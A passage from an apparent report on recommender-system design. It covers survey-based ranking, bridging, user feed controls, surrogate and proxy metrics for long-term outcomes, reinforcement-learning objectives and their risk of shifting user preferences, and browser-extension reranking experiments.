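Valued watchtime excludes hours that viewers found worthless, but it still favours longer videos. A two-hour video rated four stars adds 24 times as much as a five-minute video rated five. A viewer who needed the short video to fix a leaking tap might reasonably disagree that the long one was 24 times as valuable.

For Facebook Reels, Meta asks randomly chosen users, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" It collects thousands of answers a day on a scale from 1 to 5, converts them to yes or no, and weights them to correct for differences in who responds. A model then predicts how any viewer would answer for any video. This model can be small because it takes as inputs the main ranker's predictions of what the viewer will do.

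Meta compared this model with its previous rule for guessing people's interests:

| | Previous rule | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements overall | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Share of predicted matches that were real | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Share of real matches it found | 45.4% | 66.1% |

Both columns imply that about 39% of the videos matched the viewer's interests. A rule that always predicted "no match" would therefore have been right 61% of the time, slightly more often than the rule Meta had been using. Among 100 videos, the survey model would find about 26 of the 39 matches and wrongly label 15 others as matches.

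Reels now gives a modest boost to videos with a high predicted match and moves those with a low one down. Meta also uses the predictions earlier in the process, to find candidates that fit a person's interests. In a test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Violations of Facebook's content rules fell by 0.34%. Meta says retention also rose but gives no figure.

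Because the model relies heavily on predicted behaviour, the survey partly serves to find better weights for different kinds of engagement. The model might learn, for example, that finishing a video is a better sign of interest than commenting on it. This is useful for the same reason as Epstein and colleagues' findings about replies on X. But if a video that someone regrets and one that she treasures produce the same predicted behaviour, the model can distinguish them only through other information, such as the subject or the creator.

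### Retentive Relevance

Meta staff have also tried asking users what they expect to do. In *Retentive Relevance*, a 2026 conference paper, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues asked users of a large social media platform, which the paper doesn't name, how likely they were to return to it "to view more posts like this". The five options ran from "very unlikely" to "very likely".

The researchers first tested the question in half-hour interviews with eight Americans, who explained aloud what they thought it meant. Agreement on the main points was 87.5%, and the participants could usually distinguish the question from ones about interests or time well spent. Eight people are enough to catch confusing wording, but all were American, and the live survey ran in 18 countries and many languages.

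That survey ran in December 2024 and January 2025. It appeared after randomly chosen videos, including ones people had skipped, and collected 63,708 answers. Separate groups answered questions about whether the video matched their interests (58,872 answers) or was worth their time (76,263). The researchers weighted the answers so that respondents resembled other users in age, region and activity.

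To compare the questions, they averaged each person's answers within each type of content. Intent to return had a correlation of 0.63 with "worth your time" and 0.58 with matching interests, so the questions overlap but don't measure the same thing. Intent to return was closer to "worth your time" for videos about learning or motivation, and closer to matching interests for videos about celebrities and fashion. Intent to return also shared little information with likes, comments and other engagement.

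The main offline test measured whether a person's answer about one video helped predict if they would come back the next day. The baseline model used the person's last 28 days of activity, their activity that day and their reaction to the video. The table shows how often each model was right. "Low-signal" users are people with little recorded engagement.

| Information used | All users | Low-signal users |
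|---|---|---|
| Behaviour and background only | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Plus intent to return | 83.0% | 76.0% |
| Plus "worth your time" | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| Plus matching interests | 78.2% | 73.1% |

Only intent to return made a significant difference. For low-signal users, answering "very likely" raised the predicted chance of a visit by 8.3 percentage points, more than any like, share or comment did.

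This result is less surprising than it looks, because users were asked about returning and the outcome is whether they returned. The test also compares different people. Someone who loves the app may answer "very likely" after almost any video, and will probably return tomorrow whatever she is shown. Her answer then helps predict her behaviour but doesn't help the platform decide which video to rank first. The model's record of past activity would account for some of this enthusiasm, but probably not all.

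The live test is therefore more informative. The researchers trained a simple model to separate "likely" answers from "unlikely" ones, leaving out neutral answers because including them made it less accurate. A video got a fixed boost if the predicted probability of a "likely" answer was above 0.76. Below 0.38, it got a penalty that grew as the probability fell. Videos in between kept their original scores, so the survey had no influence where the prediction was uncertain.

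Over 14 days, sessions per user rose by 0.030%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.004% to 0.056%. (The paper reports its changes in percentage points, but percent makes more sense for a count of sessions.) Likes rose by 0.169% and skips fell by 0.188%. The clearest changes were in complaints, with reported content falling by 1.36% and "not interested" responses by 2.6%.

Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that next-day visits and a two-week test can't establish longer-term value. A longer test wouldn't fix another problem, that people can expect to return to something they would rather avoid. A man who knows that road rage videos will draw him back tomorrow can honestly answer "very likely" and still wish they wouldn't. A student who uses an app only because her classmates do could answer the same way.

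A platform that chose its survey question by how well the answers predict return visits would reject "worth your time", which added nothing in the offline test. Yet that question is more directly about whether the visit was good for the user.

### What changed when platforms used the answers

Four accounts by company staff now give results from live tests:

| Platform and question | Complaints or low ratings | Return visits |
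|---|---|---|
| Facebook Reels: does this match your interests? | Low ratings −6.84% | Up, with no figure |
| Unnamed platform: will you return for more like this? | Reports −1.36% | Sessions per user +0.03% |
| TikTok: did you like it, and is it appropriate? | Reports −1.75%, dislikes −2.57% | +0.01%, for one refinement of the model |
| Kuaishou: are you satisfied with this video? | "Dissatisfied" answers −0.65% and −1.13% in two parts of the app | +0.04% in both |

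In 2024, Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that survey-based ranking helps retention, though several platforms had told them privately that at least one of their survey models was correlated with retention. Newer results suggest that it helps, but the gains are tiny. The Kuaishou test lasted only seven days, so it can't show whether the gain persists. Companies also rarely publish the surveys that failed.

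The fall in complaints is larger and more persuasive than the improvement in survey ratings. A model trained on survey answers should improve those answers, so better ratings mainly show that the system works as intended. Reports and dislikes also fell, and these come from users who saw no survey.

Engagement rose in most of these tests, which makes the changes easy for a company to accept. The rise may also reflect which questions companies choose to ask. Li and colleagues support their survey by noting that viewers who said they were dissatisfied had also engaged less with the video than usual. Some agreement between answers and behaviour is reassuring, but a survey that always agreed with behaviour would add nothing. The survey is useful to users when the two differ, and in those cases a company may have to accept less engagement.

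### Scores that don't depend on the viewer

Surveys can't catch every fault, because people are often satisfied with a video that misleads them. Quality signals address this by scoring the item itself. Some platforms pay people to rate posts against written guidelines, and some train a model on those ratings. LinkedIn, for instance, predicts whether a post shares knowledge and advice.

Other signals use an item's origin or history. Facebook has looked at how much traffic a website gets from ordinary visits and searches, and at how central it is in the network of links between sites. If a site is popular on Facebook but hardly anyone visits it otherwise, its publisher may have learned what Facebook's ranking rewards.

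Platforms can use signals of this kind without judging what a post says. In 2019, Facebook found that people outside the United States, mostly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular American pages and groups for Black, Christian and Native American users. Their main tactic was to copy posts that already had high engagement. A survey might have missed this because the posts had been popular the first time, but a score for unoriginal content would not depend on whether readers enjoyed them. The problem was still large in 2021 and 2022, when Facebook released lists of its most-viewed posts and links. The Integrity Institute, a group of platform safety professionals, reviewed the lists and found that between 60% and 80% of the posts failed basic checks, for example because the account was anonymous or the material was copied.

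The weight quality should get depends on how it relates to engagement and retention, as Cunningham's formula describes. Using predicted survey answers can also change ranking in the same direction as using quality scores. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

That result seems to conflict with Cunningham's observation that people often call misinformation worth their time. Both can be true, because a survey prediction that favours false posts can still reduce their reach if it favours them less than predicted comments and shares do. The test covered political posts for two weeks, so it can't show whether publishers would later find false stories that also do well in surveys.

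### Approval from people who usually disagree

Some platforms judge a post's quality by who engages with it, as well as by how many people do. If 95 of a comment's 100 likes come from one political side, it may be an attack on the other. If the likes are split evenly, it probably offers something that both sides appreciate. Ranking by this kind of agreement between opposing sides is called "bridging".

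A crude bridging score could count only the likes from the less enthusiastic side, giving the first comment 5 and the second 50. Community Notes, which Twitter launched as Birdwatch, lets users of X add context to misleading posts and applies a similar idea. It favours notes approved by raters on both sides of whatever division separates them most. In 2022, Twitter's researchers found that people rated such notes more helpful, and that the notes were better at correcting false information.

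An internal Facebook study in 2020 found that comments with engagement from across the political spectrum tended to be of much higher quality than those popular with only one side. They were associated with less bullying and more helpful and respectful language. Outside researchers have since run field tests of whole feeds that use bridging.

A platform that relied on bridging alone would risk burying true reports that embarrass one party, because only that party's opponents may approve of them, while a picture of a puppy appeals to both sides. Average results can hide this problem. Bridging also requires an estimate of which side each user is on, or at least of who usually agrees with whom, and political sides are not the relevant division for a post about vaccines or a local bus route.

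### Why few people use controls

A user control lets people change their feed directly, for instance by muting a word, blocking an account or asking to see less of something. Most platforms at the workshop said that only a few percent of their users use any control apart from following accounts. By 2022, between 1% and 10% of Twitter users had opted out of the ranked feed.

Using controls takes effort now, while the benefit is uncertain and comes later, and many controls are hard to find. According to internal Meta documents quoted in a lawsuit by Massachusetts, young users rarely change their settings, and some described trying to change their notifications as "overwhelming". Platforms can help by explaining controls to new users or placing them on every post. One platform increased use as much as tenfold this way, though use may still be low if very few people used the controls before.

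The default setting can matter more than the control itself. According to a 2021 Meta document from the same lawsuit, 0.72% of people chose to hide like counts when they had to turn the feature on, while 35% left it on when it was the default.

Neither the 35% nor the 0.72% measures how many users wanted to hide likes. Some of the 35% probably never noticed the setting. But 65% turned the counts back on, so people do use controls when they dislike a default enough and can find the switch. A platform that wants to protect users can therefore reasonably start with the protective setting and make it easy to turn off.

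A control can also improve the feeds of people who never use it. Facebook found in 2022 that users gave about one negative reaction for every 200 positive ones. It trained a model on simple negative feedback, such as clicks on the X in the corner of a post, to predict which posts each user would dislike. Ranking with these predictions reduced the prevalence of viral inflammatory content by 8% to 10%. Survey results also improved, by 3.3% on whether posts were "worth your time" and by 4.3% on whether they led to useful political discussions.

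When clicking the X affects strangers' feeds, some people will click it for strategic reasons. A 2019 study of Twitter found that users reported posts to benefit themselves or a cause. Platforms respond by capping any one user's influence or giving less weight to people with a record of false reports. They can also look for complaints shared by people who usually disagree, which are less likely to be part of a campaign. At Facebook, using a score based on diverse negative reactions to an account's posts improved users' answers about whether content was high quality by more than 2%.

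### Telling the feed what to show

Newer controls let people describe what they want. Instagram's "Your Algorithm" shows each user an AI-generated summary of the topics that shape their recommendations, and lets them add topics or ask for less of one. Social Media Today reports that Instagram began testing it for Reels in October 2025 and extended it to the Explore page in April 2026. It has covered the main feed too since June 2026, and Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* says that a change made in one place applies everywhere. Meta's *User Control* lists it alongside "Dear Algo", which also lets users enter preferences directly, and custom feeds on Threads.

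According to Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, the company thinks such tools are necessary because people used to shape their feeds by choosing whom to follow, but "as recommendations took over the main feed that tool quietly stopped working." Your Algorithm doesn't restore that control, since users can't ask it for more posts from the accounts they follow (Bell, 2026, *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*).

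A list of topics also limits what users can ask for. They can ask for "less celebrity gossip" but not "fewer angry posts" or "don't show me the same theme all evening", which is closer to what the boy in New York needed from TikTok. According to EMARKETER's *Instagram's Your Algorithm gives users more feed control, raising stakes for advertisers*, Mosseri says people will later be able to ask for moods, vibes and types of content.

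Some participants at the workshop behind Cunningham and colleagues' paper had expected AI to help with this, because people's wishes are too varied for a fixed menu of buttons. They also doubted that users who ignore a single button would write whole sentences, and noted that an AI assistant would need detailed information about every post. Instagram's list of suggested topics reduces the effort of writing, since people can edit it instead of starting from nothing. Instagram is also trying to make the feature easier to reach. In *Instagram tests more algorithm controls*, Hutchinson (2026) describes one idea, letting users open it by pulling down the home screen, and quotes Mosseri as saying that some of the experiments "might not work".

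Early evidence that the feature changes what people see is anecdotal. A reporter for Engadget added snowboarding to her topics and was surprised by how quickly her Reels seemed to adjust (Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026*). Instagram also labelled a skiing clip as snowboarding. That mistake is harmless, but a similar one could matter to someone recovering from an eating disorder who asks to stop seeing diet videos.

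Social Media Today predicts that people won't use the feature, and argues that Meta is counting on this because widespread use could reduce engagement. Both claims are opinion, although the low use of older controls makes the prediction plausible. Comparing people who use the control with people who don't would be misleading, as with TikTok's reset tool. Instagram could instead invite a random half of its users to edit their topics, then ask both groups months later whether their feeds suit them.

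Much will depend on what Instagram does when a user's later behaviour conflicts with her request. Suppose a woman asks for less celebrity gossip, then watches the next three gossip videos to the end. A ranker that treats her request as one signal among thousands could soon bring the gossip back. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, it would be letting her impulsive self overrule her reflective self's decision.

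## Predicting long-term outcomes from short-term data

A team that must decide on a change after a two-week test can use a surrogate, a quickly measured quantity that predicts the change's effect on a slow outcome, such as whether people still use the app in six months. The idea comes from medicine, where researchers may judge a cancer drug by whether tumours shrink, because comparing survival would take years.

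### The surrogate index

A single early signal rarely predicts a slow outcome well. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, show how to combine several. Their method needs two sets of data. One describes past users, for whom the company has both the early signals, S, and the slow outcome, Y. The other comes from the new test, which has S but not yet Y. The company then takes three steps:

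1. It uses the past users to estimate E[Y|S], the average slow outcome among people with a given set of early signals. This is the surrogate index.
2. It calculates the index for every user in the new test.
3. It compares the average index of users who got the change with the average of those who didn't. The difference is the predicted long-term effect.

Suppose that, among past users, each extra day of use in a two-week period was associated with a 4-percentage-point higher chance of being active six months later, and each extra saved post with a 1-point higher chance. If a new ranking adds 0.05 days of use and 0.1 saved posts per user, the predicted increase in the share of users active six months later is 4 × 0.05 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.3 percentage points.

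Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job training programme in California. Their estimate, using only the first six quarters of employment data, was close to the effect measured over nine years, and its standard error was 35% smaller. An estimate based on forecasts can be more precise than one based on actual outcomes because it leaves out much of what happens to people later for unrelated reasons, such as illness. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports a similar success with discounts at the Boston Globe newspaper. After the first month, estimates from the index were indistinguishable from those based on 18 months of actual revenue.

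The forecast is reliable only under three conditions. The company must assign the change at random, as an A/B test does. The relationship between the early signals and the long-term outcome must be the same in the new test as it was among past users, an assumption economists call comparability. And the change must affect the long-term outcome only through the early signals, so that two users with the same signals have the same expected outcome whether or not they got the change. This last condition is the surrogacy assumption, and it is the hardest to defend. The company can't check it with these two sets of data, because neither records the change, the signals and the long-term outcome for the same people.

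### How the forecast can have the wrong sign

Clickbait shows how surrogacy can fail. Suppose past users who clicked on one more post a day were 0.5 percentage points more likely to be active six months later. A new ranking that favours clickbait adds 0.2 clicks a day, so the index forecasts a gain of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 points. But clickbait also disappoints people, which S doesn't record. If the disappointment lowers retention by 0.3 points, the true effect is 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2 points.

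Statisticians call it the surrogate paradox when a change improves the surrogate but harms the outcome. It can also happen when a change affects different users differently, as *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out. Imagine that 90% of users would never leave, and a change leads them to click 0.3 more times a day. The other 10% are close to leaving. They make 0.2 fewer clicks a day, and their retention falls by 2 percentage points. Average daily clicks rise by 0.25, but overall retention falls by 0.2 percentage points.

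The company could add more signals to S, such as how quickly people return from an article or how often they hide a post. This makes the surrogacy assumption more plausible, but it also makes the forecast harder to explain. Participants in the 2026 workshop described by Sigerson and colleagues said that decision-makers want to know why a forecast changed, and lose trust in a complex index when nobody can tell them.

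Unrecorded differences between users bias any forecast learned from ordinary logs, and adding more signals doesn't remove that bias either. Pandora compared estimates from several methods that use such logs with the results of its long advertising experiment. The estimates were often biased, and some had the wrong sign.

Surrogacy is doubtful for a feed, even in principle, because a new ranking stays in place after the two-week test and keeps affecting users in ways that the first two weeks of data can't capture. A training course, by contrast, ends, and its later effects can plausibly come from what people gained from it.

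Comparability can fail too, because a relationship learned in spring may not hold in December. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (Hartog, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash, daily outcomes fluctuated much more than the differences between treated and untreated users. Its method therefore predicts the difference directly. For each new test, it finds past experiments whose effects followed a similar path over the first 20 days and uses them to forecast the effect on day 55. This avoids assuming that individual users behave the same way in every experiment, but it requires many completed long experiments.

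### Using the early value of the same outcome

The simplest surrogate is the early value of the outcome itself. For example, daily use in the first two weeks can be used to predict daily use over two months. Workshop participants said more elaborate methods often predict no better.

The Netflix analysis of 200 tests, in which two-week and two-month decisions agreed about 95% of the time, used surrogates of this kind. But *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) also reports that for every 100 changes Netflix would have launched based on the two-month data, the two-week forecast would have identified only 65. Netflix would also have launched about 17 others that the longer data didn't support, although none of those was significantly harmful. Agreement is high partly because most changes had no significant effect at two months, and partly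 because the two-month average includes the first two weeks.

Zhang and colleagues still recommend the shorter tests. At 65%, Netflix would need about 53% more tests to find the same gains, but two-week tests could let it run up to four times as many. This is a good argument for using short tests to find improvements quickly, but a weaker one for using them to catch slow harm, especially on a social media feed, where distrust may take months to build up.

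### Learning from past experiments

A platform can avoid some of the bias in user data by comparing experiments instead of users. For each past experiment, an analyst plots the effect on a short-term metric, such as clicks, against the effect on the long-term outcome. If changes that raised the short-term metric also tended to raise the long-term outcome, the metric may be a good proxy in future experiments. Netflix adopted a proxy learned this way after checking it on 123 past experiments, and had computed it for 257 experiments by the time *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) appeared.

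The comparison has a trap, because both effects come from the same people. If chance puts slightly more enthusiastic users in the treated group, clicks and retention will both look higher there, even if the change did nothing. Across many experiments, such accidents create a relationship between the two metrics that has nothing to do with the changes. In Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, the problem takes this form:

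observed covariance = covariance of the true effects + covariance of the noise

Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and negative when one tends to rise as the other falls. The noise term shrinks as experiments get bigger. In the invented example below, changes that raise clicks truly tend to lower retention, because many of them put more clickbait in the feed.

| Users per experiment | True effects | Noise | What the analyst sees |
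|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | −1.0 | +3.0 | +2.0 |
| 10 million | −1.0 | +0.3 | −0.7 |

With the smaller experiments, clicks look like an excellent proxy for retention. A thousand more experiments of the same size wouldn't help, because the analyst would only estimate +2.0 more precisely.

The distortion appears in Netflix's data. Across 96 comparisons, the estimated relationship between a short-term and a long-term metric was about 50% steeper when the researchers kept one million users per experiment than when they kept 15 million. Subtracting an estimate of the noise reduced the typical error in the covariance by about 63%, judged against a corrected estimate from the full experiments. Another remedy is to divide each experiment's users randomly in half, then measure the change's effect on clicks in one half and its effect on retention in the other. Because the halves contain different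 users, the random errors in the two estimates are unrelated.

The best proxy also depends on the size of the test. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, define a proxy's quality as the correlation between its measured effect and the true long-term effect:

quality = ρ / √(1 + noise/signal)

Here ρ is the correlation between the true effects on the proxy and on the slow outcome. Signal is how much the proxy's true effects vary from one experiment to another, and noise is the chance variation in the new test. The next table compares two invented proxies.

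| Proxy | ρ | Noise/signal in a small test | Quality | Noise/signal with ten times the users | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days of use | 0.9 | 8 | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.67 |
| Clicks | 0.5 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.48 |

Days of use follow the long-term effect much more closely than clicks do, but they are too noisy to measure in the small test, so clicks are slightly better there. Tripuraneni and colleagues applied the method to 307 experiments on a large recommender system at Google, and their combined proxies compared well with several simpler choices.

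Removing shared noise doesn't always help a company choose between proxies. *The Noise Is the Signal* (Provenzano, 2026) gives an example of two proxies whose true covariances with the long-term outcome are 1.0 and 0.8. Shared noise adds 1.0 to the better one and 0.4 to the other, so the gap grows from 0.2 to 0.8. Subtracting the noise makes the estimates unbiased but shrinks the gap back to 0.2, while the uncertainty from having few experiments stays the same. The company would then need 16 times as many experiments to rank the two proxies as reliably as before.

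The same pattern appeared at the online fashion retailer Zalando, which had 262 past experiments and 69 candidate proxies. In simulations based on that archive, uncorrected estimates ordered a pair of candidates correctly 82% of the time, compared with 64% for the most aggressive correction and 85% for a mild one. Differences between the methods were in the same direction on real held-out experiments, though none was individually significant. The result depends on noise favouring the better candidates. In the clickbait case, noise favours a harmful candidate, so the correction is essential.

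A proxy can stop predicting the long-term outcome once teams try to raise it, and no statistical correction prevents this. A workshop participant described a platform that finds a link between activity after 7 days and activity after 60. If a team then sends everyone a notification every seven days, 7-day activity will rise, but its link to 60-day activity may no longer hold. The workshop also found that few platforms have enough long experiments to learn a good index, since they need at least one experiment for each signal in it. Even a few experiments, though, are useful for checking an index.

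### From judging launches to ranking posts

The surrogates described so far help people decide whether to launch a change. A platform can also put surrogates into the value function, so that they influence every feed. Each surrogate must then both predict long-term outcomes and respond to a single post.

Wang, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, made an early large-scale search at Google for short-term signals that predict long-term outcomes. They followed 2 million people who rarely visited one of the company's recommendation platforms. After five months, only 2.3% had become frequent visitors, and in a longer analysis the median time to become one was 14 weeks. This change is too rare and too slow to train a ranker on directly.

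The researchers looked for earlier behaviour that distinguished this small group from people who had started out visiting just as rarely. Their candidates included the variety of topics people consumed, how often they came back to the same item or topic, and how much of each item they finished. The researchers couldn't establish from logs that any of these behaviours causes people to return, but when they rewarded the chosen behaviours in the platform's recommender, return visits improved in live experiments.

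*Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix* (Pan, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes how Netflix builds a proxy reward from what a member does with each title. The reward might combine whether the member played a show, finished it and gave it a thumbs-up. Finishing a series can take weeks, and if Netflix waited that long, its recommendations would be out of date, particularly for new shows. One model therefore predicts the missing reactions from what the member has done so far, and a second learns to recommend titles using both the observed and the predicted reactions.

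Netflix often finds that a technically better model earns more of the proxy reward on past data but fails to improve the company's measures of long-term satisfaction in an A/B test, or even lowers them. A more capable model is better at finding titles that score well on the proxy, including those that don't improve long-term satisfaction. Pan and colleagues respond by revising the reward and testing again, so even Netflix's proxies need regular checks against slower outcomes.

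### Adding the value of later visits

Reinforcement learning goes a step further. It is a way of training software to choose actions that lead to a high total reward over time, rather than the highest reward now. For a feed, the score of a post becomes:

Q(s, a) = r + γ × E[V(s′)]

The state s is the information the system has about the user, and a is the post it might show her. The immediate reward r could be the engagement score from an ordinary value function. After she sees the post, her state becomes s′, and V(s′) is the predicted total reward from her later visits if the system keeps recommending as usual. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much those visits count.

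The table applies this to two of the posts from the earlier example, with invented values for later visits.

| Post | Immediate reward | Expected later value | Score with γ = 0 | Score with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political quarrel | 1.50 | 8.0 | 1.50 | 8.70 |
| Repair lesson | 0.74 | 9.0 | 0.74 | 8.84 |

A recommender system that counts later visits, not just the current one, shows the repair lesson instead of the quarrel, because the user is expected to get more out of the app afterwards.

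A "long-term" objective can cover a very short period if the discount factor γ is low. If γ is 0.9 per day, a reward 60 days away counts for 0.2% of its value, while with γ at 0.99 it counts for 55%. Some published systems have used discount factors of 0.4 or 0.9 per recommendation, so they looked only a few recommendations ahead.

Estimating the later value is the larger difficulty, because one post is a tiny part of two months on an app. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (Maystre, Russo and Zhao, 2024) compares the task to measuring how one unhealthy meal affects a person's lifetime health. If one post changed someone's later use by 0.0005 standard deviations, an experiment would need about 63 million users in each group to detect the effect (n = 15.7/d², where d is the effect in standard deviations).

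It is also hard to assign credit for a long-term outcome to individual recommendations. Suppose a woman finds a podcast through a search, ignores it twice on her home screen, then hears an episode in a playlist and becomes a regular listener. Her habit might not have formed if any one of these recommendations had been missing, and different teams may be responsible for each. The first may have been worthwhile only because later ones showed her the podcast again.

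Finally, a company that wants to try a new system only has logs of how people responded to the old one. If the old system had a 10% chance of making each choice the new one would make, only one in 10 billion logged sessions would match the new system for ten choices in a row. The company could simulate users instead, but the simulation would have to predict how people react to feeds they have never seen.

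In *Optimizing Long-term Value for Auction-Based Recommender Systems via On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Bhandari and colleagues (2023) dealt with this at Meta by staying close to the existing system. They estimated the long-term value of its choices and adjusted the advertising auction to favour those with higher estimates. In theory, such a step improves on the old system if the estimates are right and users don't influence each other. A six-week A/B test found a significant improvement in "conversions", such as purchases and subscriptions. The paper treats these as a proxy for long-term engagement, but advertisers would value them even if they weren't.

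### Podcasts that people stick with

For Spotify's podcast recommender, Maystre and colleagues assume that a recommendation matters in the long run mainly by starting or strengthening a habit of listening to that show. This lets their system predict three things instead of everything a listener will do: how she will respond now, how that response would change her relationship with the show, and how much more she would then listen to it over the following weeks. They call the model that makes the last prediction a "stickiness" model.

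Suppose a listener has a 20% chance of trying a celebrity interview show and a 10% chance of trying a history show. Including the first day, people who try the interview show listen on two days on average, and people who try the history show listen on seven. Recommending the interview show therefore leads to 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 expected days of listening, and recommending the history show leads to 0.1 × 7 = 0.7. A system that predicts only the first play would recommend the interview show.

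In one A/B test, the approach raised the listening time attributable to recommendations by 81% over 60 days for the users it affected. That figure doesn't show how much total listening rose, since people may have played the recommended podcasts instead of others. A larger experiment provides better evidence because it found significant improvements across the whole app. Focusing on one show at a time also made the problem manageable. In illustrative tests on past data, it cut the data needed by a factor of up to 120,000 compared with a general-purpose method.

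Podcasts suit this method because they keep releasing episodes. A social media post has no next episode, so a platform would have to track users' habits with creators, groups or topics instead.

### Pinterest's downstream rewards

Pinterest, where people browse and save images called Pins, chose a simpler method for a feed of individual posts, one that avoids full reinforcement learning. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) train ordinary models to predict what a user will do after engaging with a Pin, and reward Pins that lead to promising behaviour later in the session.

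To find that behaviour, the researchers studied people who had used Pinterest on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% then became active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. Starting from 174 measures of activity, they compared what this group did just before the change with what the others did. Given one person from each group, their model correctly identified the one who became active about 65% to 70% of the time.

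Some signals reversed when the researchers adjusted for how many Pins people had seen. Light browsing across many topics had looked like a good sign, but was then associated with less activity later. Saving Pins and exploring several topics in depth remained good signs. People also returned sooner after longer sessions, with a median difference of about two to three hours. These associations in logs don't establish causation.

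The team turned these findings into three rewards for the home feed. The first counts saves, downloads and screenshots later in the session, giving more credit to those soon after the recommended Pin. The second penalizes Pins that people open and abandon almost immediately. The third encourages interests outside a person's usual ones. The researchers chose the weights so that immediate engagement stayed about the same while measures related to retention improved. Each home-feed test used 1.5% of traffic and lasted about a month.

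| Reward | Sessions with a meaningful action | Total time spent | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deeper sessions | +0.36% | +0.10% | Weekly active users +0.1% |
| Penalty for quickly abandoned Pins | +0.16% | +0.35% | Fewer hidden and reported Pins |
| New interests | +0.10% | +0.15% | Share of weekly users with at least two kinds of interest +0.18% |

The first version of the penalty applied to any Pin that someone closed within a second. Overall results for the home feed improved, but longer measurement showed engagement and retention declining among less active users. Pinterest found that for these users, a look of more than half a second could lead to a save or another useful action, so some of the views it had penalized reflected real interest. It then lowered their threshold to half a second, and the trends became positive for both more and less active users.

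These results suggest that predicting a few later steps can slightly improve return visits. The tests were too short to show whether the gains last, and the main measure, sessions with a meaningful action, is itself a form of engagement. Pinterest's rewards also don't directly measure whether a longer session gave users more value or was just harder to stop.

### Serving preferences or changing them

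A recommender system can maximise future visits by finding what a person already wants, or by changing what she wants into something easier to supply. Micah Carroll and co-authors therefore argued in 2022 that optimising over a long horizon creates a direct incentive to manipulate users. Their paper describes how to estimate and penalise the shifts in preference that recommender systems cause.

Suppose a woman clicks on 50% of posts about her various interests and 40% of posts about celebrity gossip, but seeing ten gossip posts would give her a taste for it and raise the second figure to 70%. A ranker that maximises the chance of the next click never shows her gossip and gets 50 clicks from 100 posts. A ranker that maximises total clicks over the 100 posts shows her only gossip and gets 10 × 0.4 + 90 × 0.7 = 67 clicks. Nobody programmed the second ranker to change her taste, but doing so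 raises total clicks, despite slightly fewer clicks on the first ten posts.

The formula for Q allows this because it rewards any post that moves the user into a more profitable state. Xu and colleagues openly describe their aim as "transitioning users to states with a higher propensity to convert". Spotify designed its system to build listening habits, which the company equates with satisfaction.

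Changing someone's preferences isn't always bad. If the woman had learned to love jazz instead of gossip, the numbers could be identical, and she might be grateful. Many people want a recommender to broaden their tastes, which Pinterest attempts with its reward for new interests. But a platform can't tell from return visits alone whether a change is welcome. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, a study of Netflix, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) expect higher retention to reflect greater benefit to users, but they make no precise claim about that benefit because it depends on why people stay.

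There is also little direct evidence that deployed systems manipulate people in this way. The published tests measure listening, saves and visits, but not whether users' tastes changed or whether they welcomed the change. Optimizing only for the next click wouldn't remove the risk. A ranker trained that way isn't rewarded for steering someone's tastes over time, but it can still change them by accident if it keeps repeating whatever they last clicked on.

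Carroll and co-authors propose that, before launching a recommender, companies use a model trained on past behaviour to predict how it would change users' preferences. The company would then decide which changes are acceptable and penalise the ranker for causing others. It could, for example, compare the predicted preferences with how they would have developed without the system's influence. In their simulations, recommenders with this penalty avoided manipulation and still attracted engagement.

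Real users are harder to study, because nobody observes the preferences they would have had without a recommender. Companies can at least limit how far a new system departs from the current one, as Meta did for business reasons, and check results separately for groups such as less active users. They can also ask people whether they like how their interests have changed, although people whose tastes have changed will answer according to their new tastes. A company would learn more by asking users in advance which interests they want to develop or leave behind, then comparing their answers with what they watch six months later.

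## What outsiders can test and what laws require platforms to measure

Most experiments on ranking need the platform's help, because the platform controls the order of the feed. But researchers can run them without that help when people use social media in a web browser. Volunteers install a browser extension, a small add-on program, that reorders the feed after it reaches their computer and before it appears on the screen.

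### Reordering a feed in the browser

*Reranking Social Media Feeds* (Piccardi and colleagues, 2024), a practical guide for researchers, describes how to reorder a feed with a browser extension. The extension intercepts the posts the platform sends and passes them to the researchers' server, where a model gives each post a new score. The extension then displays the posts in the new order. It can also insert survey questions that look like ordinary posts.

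The same team used the method on X during the 2024 US presidential campaign, in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), published in *Science*. For ten days, in the feeds of some of their 1,256 participants, the researchers lowered the ranking of posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party. These participants' feelings towards the other party warmed by about 2.1 points on a "feeling thermometer" that runs from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Other participants saw more of these posts, and their feelings cooled by a similar amount.

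### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

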